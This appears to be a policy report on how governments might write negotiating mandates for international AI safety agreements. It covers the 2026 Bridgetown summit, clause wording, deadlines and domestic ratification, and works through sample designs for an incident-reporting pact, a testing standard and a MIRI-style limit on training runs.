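| Meeting time | Up to two days a year | 21 plenary days planned for 2022 and 2023 | None planned |
| Deadline | None for an agreement | 15 November 2023, later 30 April 2024 | None, or one year |

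### What Bridgetown asked for, and what followed

The Bridgetown column has alternatives because Secretary-General Guterres made two different requests on the day of the summit, 23 November 2026. He called on member states to "begin discussions on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework", according to allAfrica (2026). Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* quotes him asking them "to develop within the next year" a framework with independent oversight. A government could satisfy the first request by attending one meeting, but the second requires a finished framework, with oversight, by November 2027.

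Three days earlier, Guterres's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had said the framework was "not a treaty" and "not regulation", but something countries could use to build their own safety systems, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Guterres listed common approaches to testing and independent evaluation of advanced models among the framework's contents, so its subject overlaps with that of a testing standard. But as Gill describes it, a government could endorse the framework and treat all of it as voluntary.

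The summit also issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* reported that the hosts' closing declaration contains no firm funding pledges. Guterres hopes for about $3 billion in initial pledges to a capacity fund, but the declaration names no donors.

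Attending did not commit governments to a framework, because the organisers had planned no negotiated outcome. The Secretary-General cannot open talks between states on his own authority. A government would have to take up his call, for instance by sponsoring a General Assembly resolution, and as of early December none appears to have done so. Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, and his successor may have other priorities.

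The most likely sponsors are the states behind the September call for control of frontier models, led by Norway and Finland. By 20 November, 32 states and the European Commission had backed the call, according to Global Issues. If these governments want more than another discussion, they will have to write the mandate themselves.

### Writing the clauses

The chair uses the purpose clause to decide which proposals to rule out. "To promote safe and beneficial AI for all" rules out almost nothing. A narrower clause, such as "to reduce the risk of large-scale harm from frontier AI models by testing them before release", keeps the talks on one subject. Resolution 79/325 gives the dialogue seven themes, from safe systems to open-source software. Developing countries had good reason to want capacity-building among them. According to the United Nations, Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China,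 called it a core priority. But a government that wants to avoid safety duties can also support a broad purpose and let the other themes take up the time.

A mandate to negotiate on "artificial intelligence systems" covers spam filters as well as frontier models, so a government with frontier developers can stall by arguing for months about which systems deserve attention. It has less room to do this if the mandate specifies "general-purpose models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, whoever trains them" and leaves only the amount to the talks. Resolution 79/325 excludes military uses, which its drafters first spelled out in June 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. The same exclusion in a training limit would let a government exempt a training run by calling it military.

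A mandate for "an appropriate instrument" leaves the legal form open, which suits opponents of binding rules. They can join the drafting, have provisions deleted for the sake of consensus, and argue at the end that the text should only be a declaration. A mandate for "a legally binding instrument" prevents this, but it may keep a critical state away. If the United States or China will not accept those words at the start, the mandate could say that participants will decide the form by the end of the second session. They would then at least know whether the text was meant to be binding before they negotiated the hardest paragraphs.

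Inviting "all relevant stakeholders" leads to a dispute over who they are, which a state can use to delay the talks, as Russia did in Geneva over observers. The Council of Europe instead listed who could take part. Each member state had one vote, however many people it sent. The EU and five observer states, including the United States and Japan, could attend without a vote, as could Israel and about 20 named organisations, and others could apply. However, the list did not cover who could attend the drafting, and governments later drafted the text in a group without civil society. A stronger clause would name both the observers and the meetings they may attend.

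The clause "The committee shall make every effort to reach consensus" does not specify what happens if the effort fails. The default rules then apply, which favour the majority in a General Assembly committee and any one unwilling participant in a small group. The mandate should add "and, failing that, shall decide by two-thirds of the states present and voting", and state that this applies from the first meeting. The Council of Europe's committee could avoid arguing over its decision rule because its terms of reference pointed to existing rules of procedure.

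A chair who may only "facilitate consultations" has to wait for delegations to supply a text, and the large delegations can supply the most. The Council of Europe's chair had produced a full first draft by October 2022, including definitions, principles and final clauses. A mandate can require such a draft with the wording "the chair shall circulate a draft before the second session, which shall be the basis for negotiation". The risk is that the chair will write what their own government wants. Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country as in Resolution 79/325, would reduce that risk but probably work more slowly.

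### Deadlines, and how quickly a number goes out of date

If a committee only has to finish "as soon as possible", a state that is content without an agreement can let the talks run on. A stronger clause sets a deadline and provides enough meeting days to finish by then. At two days a year, the UN dialogue would need more than ten years to match the 21 days of plenary meetings that the Council of Europe planned for its committee's first two years.

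That committee missed its November 2023 deadline, and the Council of Europe extended the deadline to 30 April 2024. The committee finished drafting in March, according to the European Commission (2025), and ministers adopted the convention in May. This was a modest delay for a treaty, but most members wanted a convention, so it is hard to say how much the deadline helped.

A deadline can make delegates reveal their final positions and make ministers take decisions that officials have put off, but it cannot make a government want an agreement. Most of the pressure falls on whoever would lose more if the talks failed, usually the agreement's supporters, who may weaken the text to finish on time.

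Another reason to hurry is that AI changes during the negotiations. The Council of Europe's drafters began work in June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. On 8 November 2023, a week before their first deadline, the OECD revised its definition of an AI system, and the convention uses the new version. Drafters can adapt a treaty of general principles to such changes fairly easily, but not one that contains numbers.

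Suppose delegates cap training runs at 10²⁶ operations, and better methods cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third each year, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate for language models. After three years, a run at the cap would achieve what took about 27 times as many operations when delegates chose the number, and after four years, about 81 times as many. The treaty would then allow systems that its drafters had meant to prevent. For comparison, the Council of Europe's convention is still not in force more than four years after ministers asked for a binding text.

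The mandate should therefore tell drafters to put such numbers in an annex that the parties can change without a new round of ratifications. Under the Montreal Protocol, for example, a two-thirds vote that meets certain conditions can tighten the limits on chemicals already listed, and the change binds every party, including those that voted against it. If the mandate only allows "annexes as appropriate", a government whose developers are close to the cap can insist on ordinary amendments, which bind only the states that ratify them. Governments will probably also want to limit how far a vote can move the number.

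Someone also has to work out what the new number should be. If the mandate states that the committee "may consult relevant experts", governments with leading developers will supply much of the expertise, and other delegations will struggle to check a claim that some test or inspection is impossible. A better mandate would require an independent panel to answer the chair's written questions within 60 days and publish its answers.

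The UN's scientific panel could do this, since its members serve in a personal capacity, must disclose conflicts of interest and include no more than two people of the same nationality or affiliation. However, its annual report has to be "non-prescriptive", so the panel could probably tell delegates which models a threshold would cover but not which threshold to choose. Technical work can also start before there is a mandate. In 1976, an international group of experts began working on seismic detection of nuclear explosions, eighteen years before negotiations on the 1996 test-ban treaty started.

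Lastly, the mandate has to say what happens if the deadline passes. Without such a clause, the usual result is an extension, as in Geneva. The mandate could instead require the chair to send the latest draft to the General Assembly for a decision. A target date helped supporters of the test ban in a similar way. In 1995 the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty had called for a test ban by the end of 1996, so when India blocked the text in August 1996, the ban's supporters had a reason to take it to the Assembly at once.

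A successful negotiation also needs a follow-up plan, because a committee's mandate usually ends before its treaty enters into force. The Council of Europe asked a successor committee to look after the AI convention and promote signatures and ratifications until the parties can hold their own conference.

### Instructions from home

Negotiators also have instructions from their own governments on what they may offer and accept. Governments often keep these instructions secret because the other side would otherwise know how far a delegate could go.

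The European Commission needs authorisation to open negotiations from the Council of the European Union, which represents the member governments and is separate from the Council of Europe. The Commission asked for it on 18 August 2022, seven weeks after the Council of Europe's ministers had called for a binding instrument. In October the governments were still considering two versions of the authorisation, set out in the Council of the European Union's *Draft Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022).

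Under both versions, the Commission could negotiate only on matters that belong exclusively to the EU. It had to report regularly to a working party of national officials and keep the convention consistent with the EU's proposed AI Act. The versions differed on national security. One described it as the sole responsibility of each member state but did not require the Commission to keep it out of the convention. The other did require this, because the proposed AI Act excluded national security. The first draft of the convention covered national security, so the Commission would have had to press for its removal under the version that excluded it.

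The EU can also reject an agreement after negotiating it. The Council decides whether to sign and conclude the agreement, and the European Parliament usually has to consent. In January 2012 the EU and 22 of its member states signed the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, which they had negotiated with the United States, Japan and others. After large street protests, the Parliament rejected it that July by 478 votes to 39, with 165 abstentions, and it never entered into force.

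In the United States, a treaty needs two-thirds approval in the Senate, which can vote it down or never vote on it. In December 2012, the Senate voted 61 to 38 for the UN convention on the rights of people with disabilities, five votes too few, even though American law had served as a model for it.

US senators sometimes say in advance what they will reject. In July 1997 they voted 95 to 0 for a resolution opposing any climate treaty that set limits for developed countries without new commitments from developing ones. That December, American negotiators accepted such a treaty in Kyoto, and no president has sent it to the Senate.

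Negotiators can also word an agreement so that it doesn't need the Senate's consent. The final draft of the Paris climate agreement in 2015 said that developed countries "shall" adopt economy-wide targets for cutting emissions. The Americans insisted on "should", because a new legal duty might have required that consent. The organisers corrected the word as a drafting error. President Obama then joined the agreement without a Senate vote, and the next president withdrew from it the same way.

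A mandate can reveal these domestic vetoes earlier, though it cannot remove them. It can call for each delegation to state at the first session which approvals it will need, and it can schedule a break before the last session for consultations at home. Delegations should also talk directly to each other's legislators, because a delegate who says that the Senate would never accept a clause may be right or may simply not want the clause.

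### A sample mandate

The following invented mandate is for a General Assembly committee that would negotiate a treaty on testing frontier models:

| Clause | Text | Note |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The committee shall negotiate a treaty to reduce the risk of large-scale harm from frontier AI models by requiring independent tests before release. | Capacity-building fits in as help with testing, but not as a separate subject. |
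| Scope | The treaty shall cover general-purpose models trained above a computing threshold, whoever trains them. The threshold shall be in an annex that the parties can change by a two-thirds vote. | Delegates can argue about the number, but not about whether to have one. |
| Legal form | The treaty shall be legally binding. | Opponents have to fight this sentence in the Assembly, where they have no veto. |
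| Participants | All UN member states may take part and vote. The EU and the organisations listed below may attend and speak at all formal meetings, without a vote. | The EU's 27 members already have votes. |
| Decision rule | The committee shall seek consensus and, failing that, decide by two-thirds of the states present and voting. This rule applies from the first meeting. | The first session can begin with the subject itself. |
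| Chair | The chair shall circulate a full draft before the second session. The chair alone may announce that efforts at consensus have failed and, from month 18, shall rule on this within a week if any state asks. | Reluctant members of the bureau cannot hold up a vote. |
| Deadline | The committee shall meet for at least 40 days and finish within 24 months, including a 60-day break before the last session for consultations at home. | The Council of Europe's committee took about 21 months with far fewer members. |
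| Technical advice | The UN scientific panel shall answer the chair's written questions within 60 days and publish its answers. | This would add to the panel's present tasks. |
| If no text is ready | The chair shall send the latest draft to the Assembly, which shall vote on whether to adopt it, extend the talks once by six months, or end them. | Opponents cannot keep the committee going just to discourage talks elsewhere. |

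Opponents would try to soften almost every line, and supporters may have to give up some to get a majority. The number of meeting days is probably the easiest to concede, because the committee can ask for more later. The decision rule and the last clause are the most important to keep, because without them a minority can prevent the committee from ever reaching a decision.

Supporters can spot a failing mandate early. If the voting rule is undecided when the first session opens, delegates will probably spend nearly all of that session on it. Leaving the legal form open is a bad sign when the states that opposed binding rules can also block the later decision on it. This did little harm in the Council of Europe, because ministers settled the question within six months. Other warning signs are only a few meeting days a year, no one responsible for writing a draft, and an extension that nobody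 has to justify.

If a critical state sends researchers or junior diplomats to a session meant to settle text, it has probably not authorised them to agree to anything. The other delegations may then spend the session making concessions to people who can't offer any in return.

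## Three sample agreements worked through

This section applies the earlier steps to a pact on reporting incidents, a common testing standard and a limit on training. The designs are illustrations rather than forecasts. No government has proposed any of them in this form, and negotiators would surely change the numbers.

| | Incident pact | Testing standard | Training limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical states | The United States and China, for crises between them | None for the tests; the United States and China for a duty to pause | The United States, China and, over time, any state that could exceed the cap |
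| Forum | Eight governments, with others free to join later | General Assembly committee | The United States and China, then chip suppliers and others while the text is still a draft |
| Decision rule | Consensus, then two-thirds | Consensus, then two-thirds | Both founders must accept the cap and the checks; two-thirds for the rest |
| Entry into force | Three ratifications | 30 ratifications, three of them from members with a testing institute; the duty to pause also needs the United States and China | The United States, China and five others |
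| If talks stall | Leave disputed types of incident to voluntary reporting | The Assembly votes on the latest draft | Agree on advance notice of large training runs and joint trials of inspections |

### A pact to report serious incidents

Governments in this pact would warn each other when an AI system causes serious harm across a border, or nearly does. The closest precedent is the 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. That April, the Soviet Union said nothing about the explosion at Chernobyl until Swedish monitors picked up the radiation two days later. Governments adopted the convention in September, and it entered into force in October because it needed the consent of only three states. They moved quickly partly because the accident was recent and partly because the IAEA could host the talks, whereas AI has no such agency.

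The sample pact starts with the United States, China and six other governments that host AI developers or large data centres. Six of eight votes is enough for a two-thirds majority, so the other six governments could adopt the text even if the United States and China both voted no. Those two could still warn each other through their planned bilateral channel.

The list of reportable incidents will probably be the hardest part to agree on, especially for military systems. The 1986 convention had the same problem with nuclear weapons, and it lets states report weapons accidents voluntarily. The sample pact would also make reporting voluntary for any disputed type of incident, so that one dispute doesn't delay agreement on the rest.

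Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, argue that companies should have to report harm caused by AI and that citizens should be able to report it. The pact should require each party to set up such a system at home, because a government without one could truthfully say it had no reports to pass on.

Scholefield and her co-authors also want incident reports because they suspect that people may support strong rules only after seeing evidence of concrete harm, which the reports would provide. If they are right, the pact would make the other two agreements easier to reach. A government that opposes those agreements might refuse the pact for that reason, even if the pact itself would burden it little.

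### A standard for testing and reporting

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, proposed in the same paper, is a good starting point for the second design. It would apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Government AI safety institutes would evaluate these models during development, with access to their inner workings. Accredited private auditors could check the developer's security and risk management, and cloud companies would report how much computing their customers use. If the institutes found a model's risk unacceptable, the states in the treaty would have to make sure its development paused.

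The paper concludes that the treaty cannot be effective without the United States and China. The duty to pause, which amounts to a temporary training limit, does need both countries, but the tests do not. The sample design therefore puts the duty to pause in a separate protocol that enters into force only once both have ratified it, so that the tests can start without them.

The paper lets the institutes set the computing threshold. This leaves a lot open, because the proposals the paper reviews put the first threshold anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. The paper also gives the institutes no decision rule. Under consensus, the American institute could keep the threshold above most American models. In the sample design, two-thirds of the institutes can change the threshold.

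A government could also protect its own companies when the institutes judge a particular model. Scholefield and colleagues note that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in its own country, so the institutes would have to accept each other's results. In practice, this would let the home government veto any finding against its companies.

That veto is easy to use because, given the state of the science, a government that wants to clear a model will usually find an argument for doing so. Britain's institute has said that evaluations can't currently certify a system as safe. A bad result can also be disputed, since a model that answers biology questions well may not be able to help a novice make a weapon.

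In the sample design, the home institute and two foreign ones examine each model together, and any two of them can declare the risk unacceptable. Developers would worry about their trade secrets. The British and American institutes set some precedent by jointly testing OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the two countries are close allies. It is much harder to imagine Chinese inspectors examining an unreleased American model.

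The entry condition requires three ratifications from members with a testing institute, because a standard backed by thirty governments would mean little if none of them could test anything. Scholefield and colleagues listed seven such institutes in early 2025: Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada each had one. Five of the seven would have to stay out to block the treaty.

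### MIRI's draft of a training limit

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. To prevent this, its governance team has drafted a fifteen-article treaty, published in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

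The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. This is a low cap, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as many. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either side can refuse. Parties must keep any group of chips with more combined computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s in monitored facilities. The draft also restricts research into better training methods, because better methods would weaken the cap.

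**Participation and decisions.** MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the draft as a bilateral agreement between the United States and China that other countries would join later. The two countries are the first members of an Executive Council and "perhaps ultimately" the only ones. The Council acts by consensus, and each member can veto decisions of the technical body that runs the agreement day to day. The Council can invite other parties to take part in its debates. Scher and his co-authors leave open who else might get a seat, and expect the answer to depend on bargaining power.

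The draft gives states good reason to join, because it presumes approval for AI chip sales between members and presumes that sales to outsiders are forbidden. But none of its fifteen articles explains how a state joins or when the agreement enters into force. Under the default rules of the Vienna Convention, even a small country that joined early could keep out a larger one. The sample design avoids this by opening the treaty to any state that accepts inspections.

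**Amendments.** An amendment takes effect once the Council's members agree on it. Other parties can recommend changes and attend a review conference every three years, but the Council doesn't have to follow their advice. A country that joins accepts in advance any amendments the United States and China later agree on. A chip supplier has most of its influence before it joins, and should use that influence to get a Council seat or a vote on amendments.

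**Withdrawal.** The agreement has no end date, but a party can leave with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, a condition common in arms control treaties. During that year it must hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes well beyond older treaties. The United States Senate seems unlikely to approve a treaty that the country could leave only by giving up its AI industry.

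MIRI doesn't expect governments to adopt all this at once. In the path it sketches, the two countries first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, and each starts tracking its own chips. They then set up secure channels, disclose their most powerful systems to each other and give notice of large training runs. They negotiate limits and test the inspections together only after taking these steps. Other countries join the resulting agreement, and its members try to persuade the holdouts.

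The full report presents this path as hypothetical. Its assessment in 2025 was that neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to stop. Washington and Beijing have since agreed to set up an incident channel, a second-stage step, without having made the first-stage promise on cyberattacks. The order of the early steps may not matter much. Moving from disclosure to limits is a far larger step because it is the first that requires a government to give up something it wants.

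### Testing the designs against four refusals

In the table below, one state refuses and stays out while everyone else is willing to go ahead:

| Who refuses | Incident pact | Testing standard | Training limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Defeats part of the purpose | Defeats part of the purpose; blocks entry into force of the duty to pause | Blocks adoption |
| China | Defeats part of the purpose | Defeats part of the purpose; blocks entry into force of the duty to pause | Blocks adoption |
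| A chip-supplying state | Little harm | Little harm | Can defeat the purpose |
| A state with little AI capacity | Little harm | Little harm | Little harm at first |

**The incident pact without the United States or China.** If the United States refused to join, the other governments would get no official warning of incidents at American laboratories and might first hear of them from the victims. They could still share what they saw on their own networks, which is useful when the same system attacks several countries. If China refused, the pact would lose warnings about Chinese systems. In either case, the pact couldn't calm a crisis between the two powers, so a designer who cares mainly about that should treat the refusal as defeating the pact's purpose.

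**The testing standard without the United States or China.** Members could still require tests before an American company sold a model in their markets. But institutes need the developer's cooperation to look inside a model, and the US government could forbid that cooperation. Members would then have to choose between shallow tests and doing without some of the best models. China poses a different problem because many of its leading models are open-weight, so people could download an untested one even if no company was allowed to sell it.

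**The training limit without the United States or China.** The result depends on when the country refuses. A government that objects during the talks blocks adoption. If its president signs but its legislature then refuses to approve the agreement, that blocks entry into force instead. The later refusal would be worse for the supporters because they would already have made their best concessions, as happened with the Council of Europe's AI convention.

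**The training limit without a chip supplier.** If Taiwan refused to join and kept selling chips to countries outside the agreement, one of them could buy enough to exceed the cap. But TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML. If the Netherlands had joined, it could stop new deliveries and repairs, which would eventually hurt TSMC's production. If instead Taiwan joined and the Netherlands refused, an outsider could buy the machines but would still need years to build a chip industry around them. A refusal therefore does the most damage when the supplier sells finished chips and can manage without the other suppliers.

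Taiwan could also comply without signing. It already accepts nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA, and Scher and colleagues suggest something similar for AI. Beijing might tolerate such an arrangement more easily than a Taiwanese signature.

If a state with little AI capacity refuses to join the training limit, how much that matters depends on the cap. According to a table in MIRI's draft, 100 H100 chips could reach 10²⁴ operations in about 117 days. At the draft's price of $500,000 for 16 chips, they would cost roughly $3 million in 2025, which almost any government could afford. If the cap were 10²⁶ operations, reaching it in the same time would take 10,000 chips and about $310 million. A lower cap is safer if everyone obeys it, but more countries could afford to break it.

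For now, a small country that exceeded the lower cap would get a model that was unremarkable even in 2025. The danger would grow if training methods kept improving. The draft would deny chips to non-members, which should work better against a poor country than a rich one. But Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and one million H100s into China, and a small training run needs only 100.

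### How later decisions can restore a veto

These refusals come before the agreement takes effect. After that, the parties still have to decide when to relax the limit, and the rule for that decision can give a state a veto it didn't have during the talks.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how an AI limit might end. None of the older treaties it surveys, including those on nuclear weapons, warships and the ozone layer, lists conditions under which it would end because its purpose had been achieved. Their provisions on ending mainly cover states that want to leave early. Omitting such conditions makes sense for biological weapons, which nobody expects to become safe. But many supporters of an AI limit expect to lift it one day, and governments will want to know how that would happen before they sign.

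Finke recommends a five-year term. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, covering AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The parties would then have to agree on these conditions. If they didn't, they could agree to extend the limit by two years or end it. He gives the parties the final say because an independent organisation might set conditions that were too lax for some and too strict for others.

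That is reasonable, but extending the limit also requires agreement. Without it, the limit would presumably lapse after five years, so a government that wanted to resume training would only have to reject every proposal until then. Finke assumes that China and the NATO countries sign, which makes 33 states. If all of them had to agree to an extension, Iceland could end the limit for the United States and China by refusing.

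Finke suggests letting a designated group of signatories decide if unanimity seems too unlikely. That removes Iceland's veto, but if the group's members must all agree, each of them still has a veto. One possible condition for lifting the limit is the creation of a joint global AI project. Finke warns that if the text required a particular country to take part, that country could keep the limit in force by staying out.

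Under the MIRI draft, by contrast, the limit continues until the Council agrees to change it, so either the United States or China can block a relaxation. Scher and colleagues see this as protection against short-term pressure to weaken the rules, but either country can also veto stricter ones. The head of the technical body can lower the limit in an emergency, but the change expires after thirty days unless the Council approves it. If researchers found a much cheaper way to train powerful systems, one member could keep the old limit by withholding its approval.

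| If the parties can't agree | Who gains by refusing |
|---|---|
| The limit ends | A state that wants to resume training |
| The limit continues unchanged | A state that wants to prevent a higher cap, or a lower one |
| A majority decides | No single state, though an outvoted one may leave |

The third rule appears in a related version of the draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its 15-member council consists of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. If the council can't reach consensus on a technical change within 24 hours, a majority of those voting decides. Ten members make a quorum, so as few as six votes could change the cap over the objections of both the United States and China. Neither is likely to accept that rule, though it would appeal to almost every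 other country.

Inspections have the same problem. Under the MIRI draft, a party that suspects cheating can ask for a short-notice "challenge inspection", but the Council must approve it by consensus. The United States and China could therefore each block an inspection of their own sites. The draft models these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. The MIRI draft also provides for constant monitoring at declared sites and lets both countries use their own intelligence services, but challenge inspections are meant for undeclared sites.

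The sample training limit sets a different default for each decision:

- The limit continues after five years unless the parties agree to relax it. That takes the consent of the United States, China and a majority of the other parties.
- The cap falls every year by an amount fixed in the treaty, unless the United States and China agree to hold it steady. Neither can keep an outdated cap by doing nothing.
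- An inspection that either of them requests goes ahead unless both object.

The first of these rules may deter governments that would sign a five-year limit but not an open-ended one. If so, Finke's expiry date could be worth accepting to get them to join, and supporters would at least know that they had to win agreement on the limit again within five years.

The strength of a veto over relaxing the limit also depends on the rules for leaving. Finke recommends four months' notice, compared with MIRI's twelve. He is considering a case where a country outside the agreement suddenly acquires enough chips to catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would have time to leave and respond. But short notice also helps a member that wants a head start on the others. MIRI's longer period protects the remaining members better, at least on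 paper, but if the United States gave notice, it would still sit on the Council for that year, and the Council could not take any decision against it without its consent.

One state's departure can also end the limit for everyone. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which capped the size of the leading navies, had this rule. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty lapsed for all five powers two years later. If an AI agreement suspends its cap when the United States or China leaves, it should keep the inspections so the remaining members can see what the others are building.

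### Can a limit work without a capable state?

The basic objection is that the members would stop while the outsider continued. Scher and colleagues accept this, and estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't restrain anyone else, the next country would probably reach the present frontier within a couple of years. By then the members would have given up their lead, and the world would be no safer.

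One response is to act against the outsider. The MIRI draft starts with chip controls, sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, it allows members to sabotage, seize or destroy the equipment a country is using to develop superintelligence. It cites the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme and the air strikes of June 2025 as precedents. These precedents show that states sometimes take such action, but they are weaker evidence that it works. The draft's commentary acknowledges that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

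The draft justifies pre-emptive strikes as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers would deny that a training run qualifies. Members can promise not to treat each other's strikes as aggression, but that promise can't bind the country they bomb. The draft tries to prevent abuse by requiring a public explanation and forbidding annexation. The Council also reviews each strike afterwards, but it acts by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

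The threat of action against non-parties is most believable when the target is much weaker than the members, so it is a plausible way to deal with the fast followers but a poor way to deal with the two leaders. If the United States and China agreed on a limit and a mid-sized country refused, they could probably cut off its chip supply and would rarely need to go further. If the outsider were the United States or China, the members would be threatening a nuclear power over its most valuable industry. They could also appeal to the Security Council, as the draft suggests, but either country could veto any resolution.

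The other reply is to begin with smaller steps that are useful even if a capable state stays out. Governments can count their chips, report large training runs and develop inspection methods before anyone agrees to a cap. The commentary in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* accepts that some governments may prefer measures that only keep a later halt possible, but it advises against waiting because the danger may not become much clearer before it is too late. Scher and colleagues add that delay spreads more chips around the world and gives governments time to build secret facilities.

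That is a good argument against small steps that achieve nothing by themselves, such as another declaration of principles. It has less force against chip tracking, which makes a later limit easier to verify. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty is also a kind of smaller step, because its members keep training until a test finds an unacceptable risk. A government that doubts the danger can sign it and expect never to have to pause. But if a test did find such a risk, the members would face the original objection again, with a capable rival still outside the treaty.

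The two replies can also conflict. In the second stage of MIRI's path, the United States and China tell each other where their data centres are, and other countries begin to disclose how many they have. The final agreement would allow members to attack data centres in countries that refuse to join or later leave. A government that hasn't decided whether to join may not want to disclose sites that members could later attack. Negotiators could first ask for totals, such as the number of chips in the country, and ask for exact locations only after a state has ratified.
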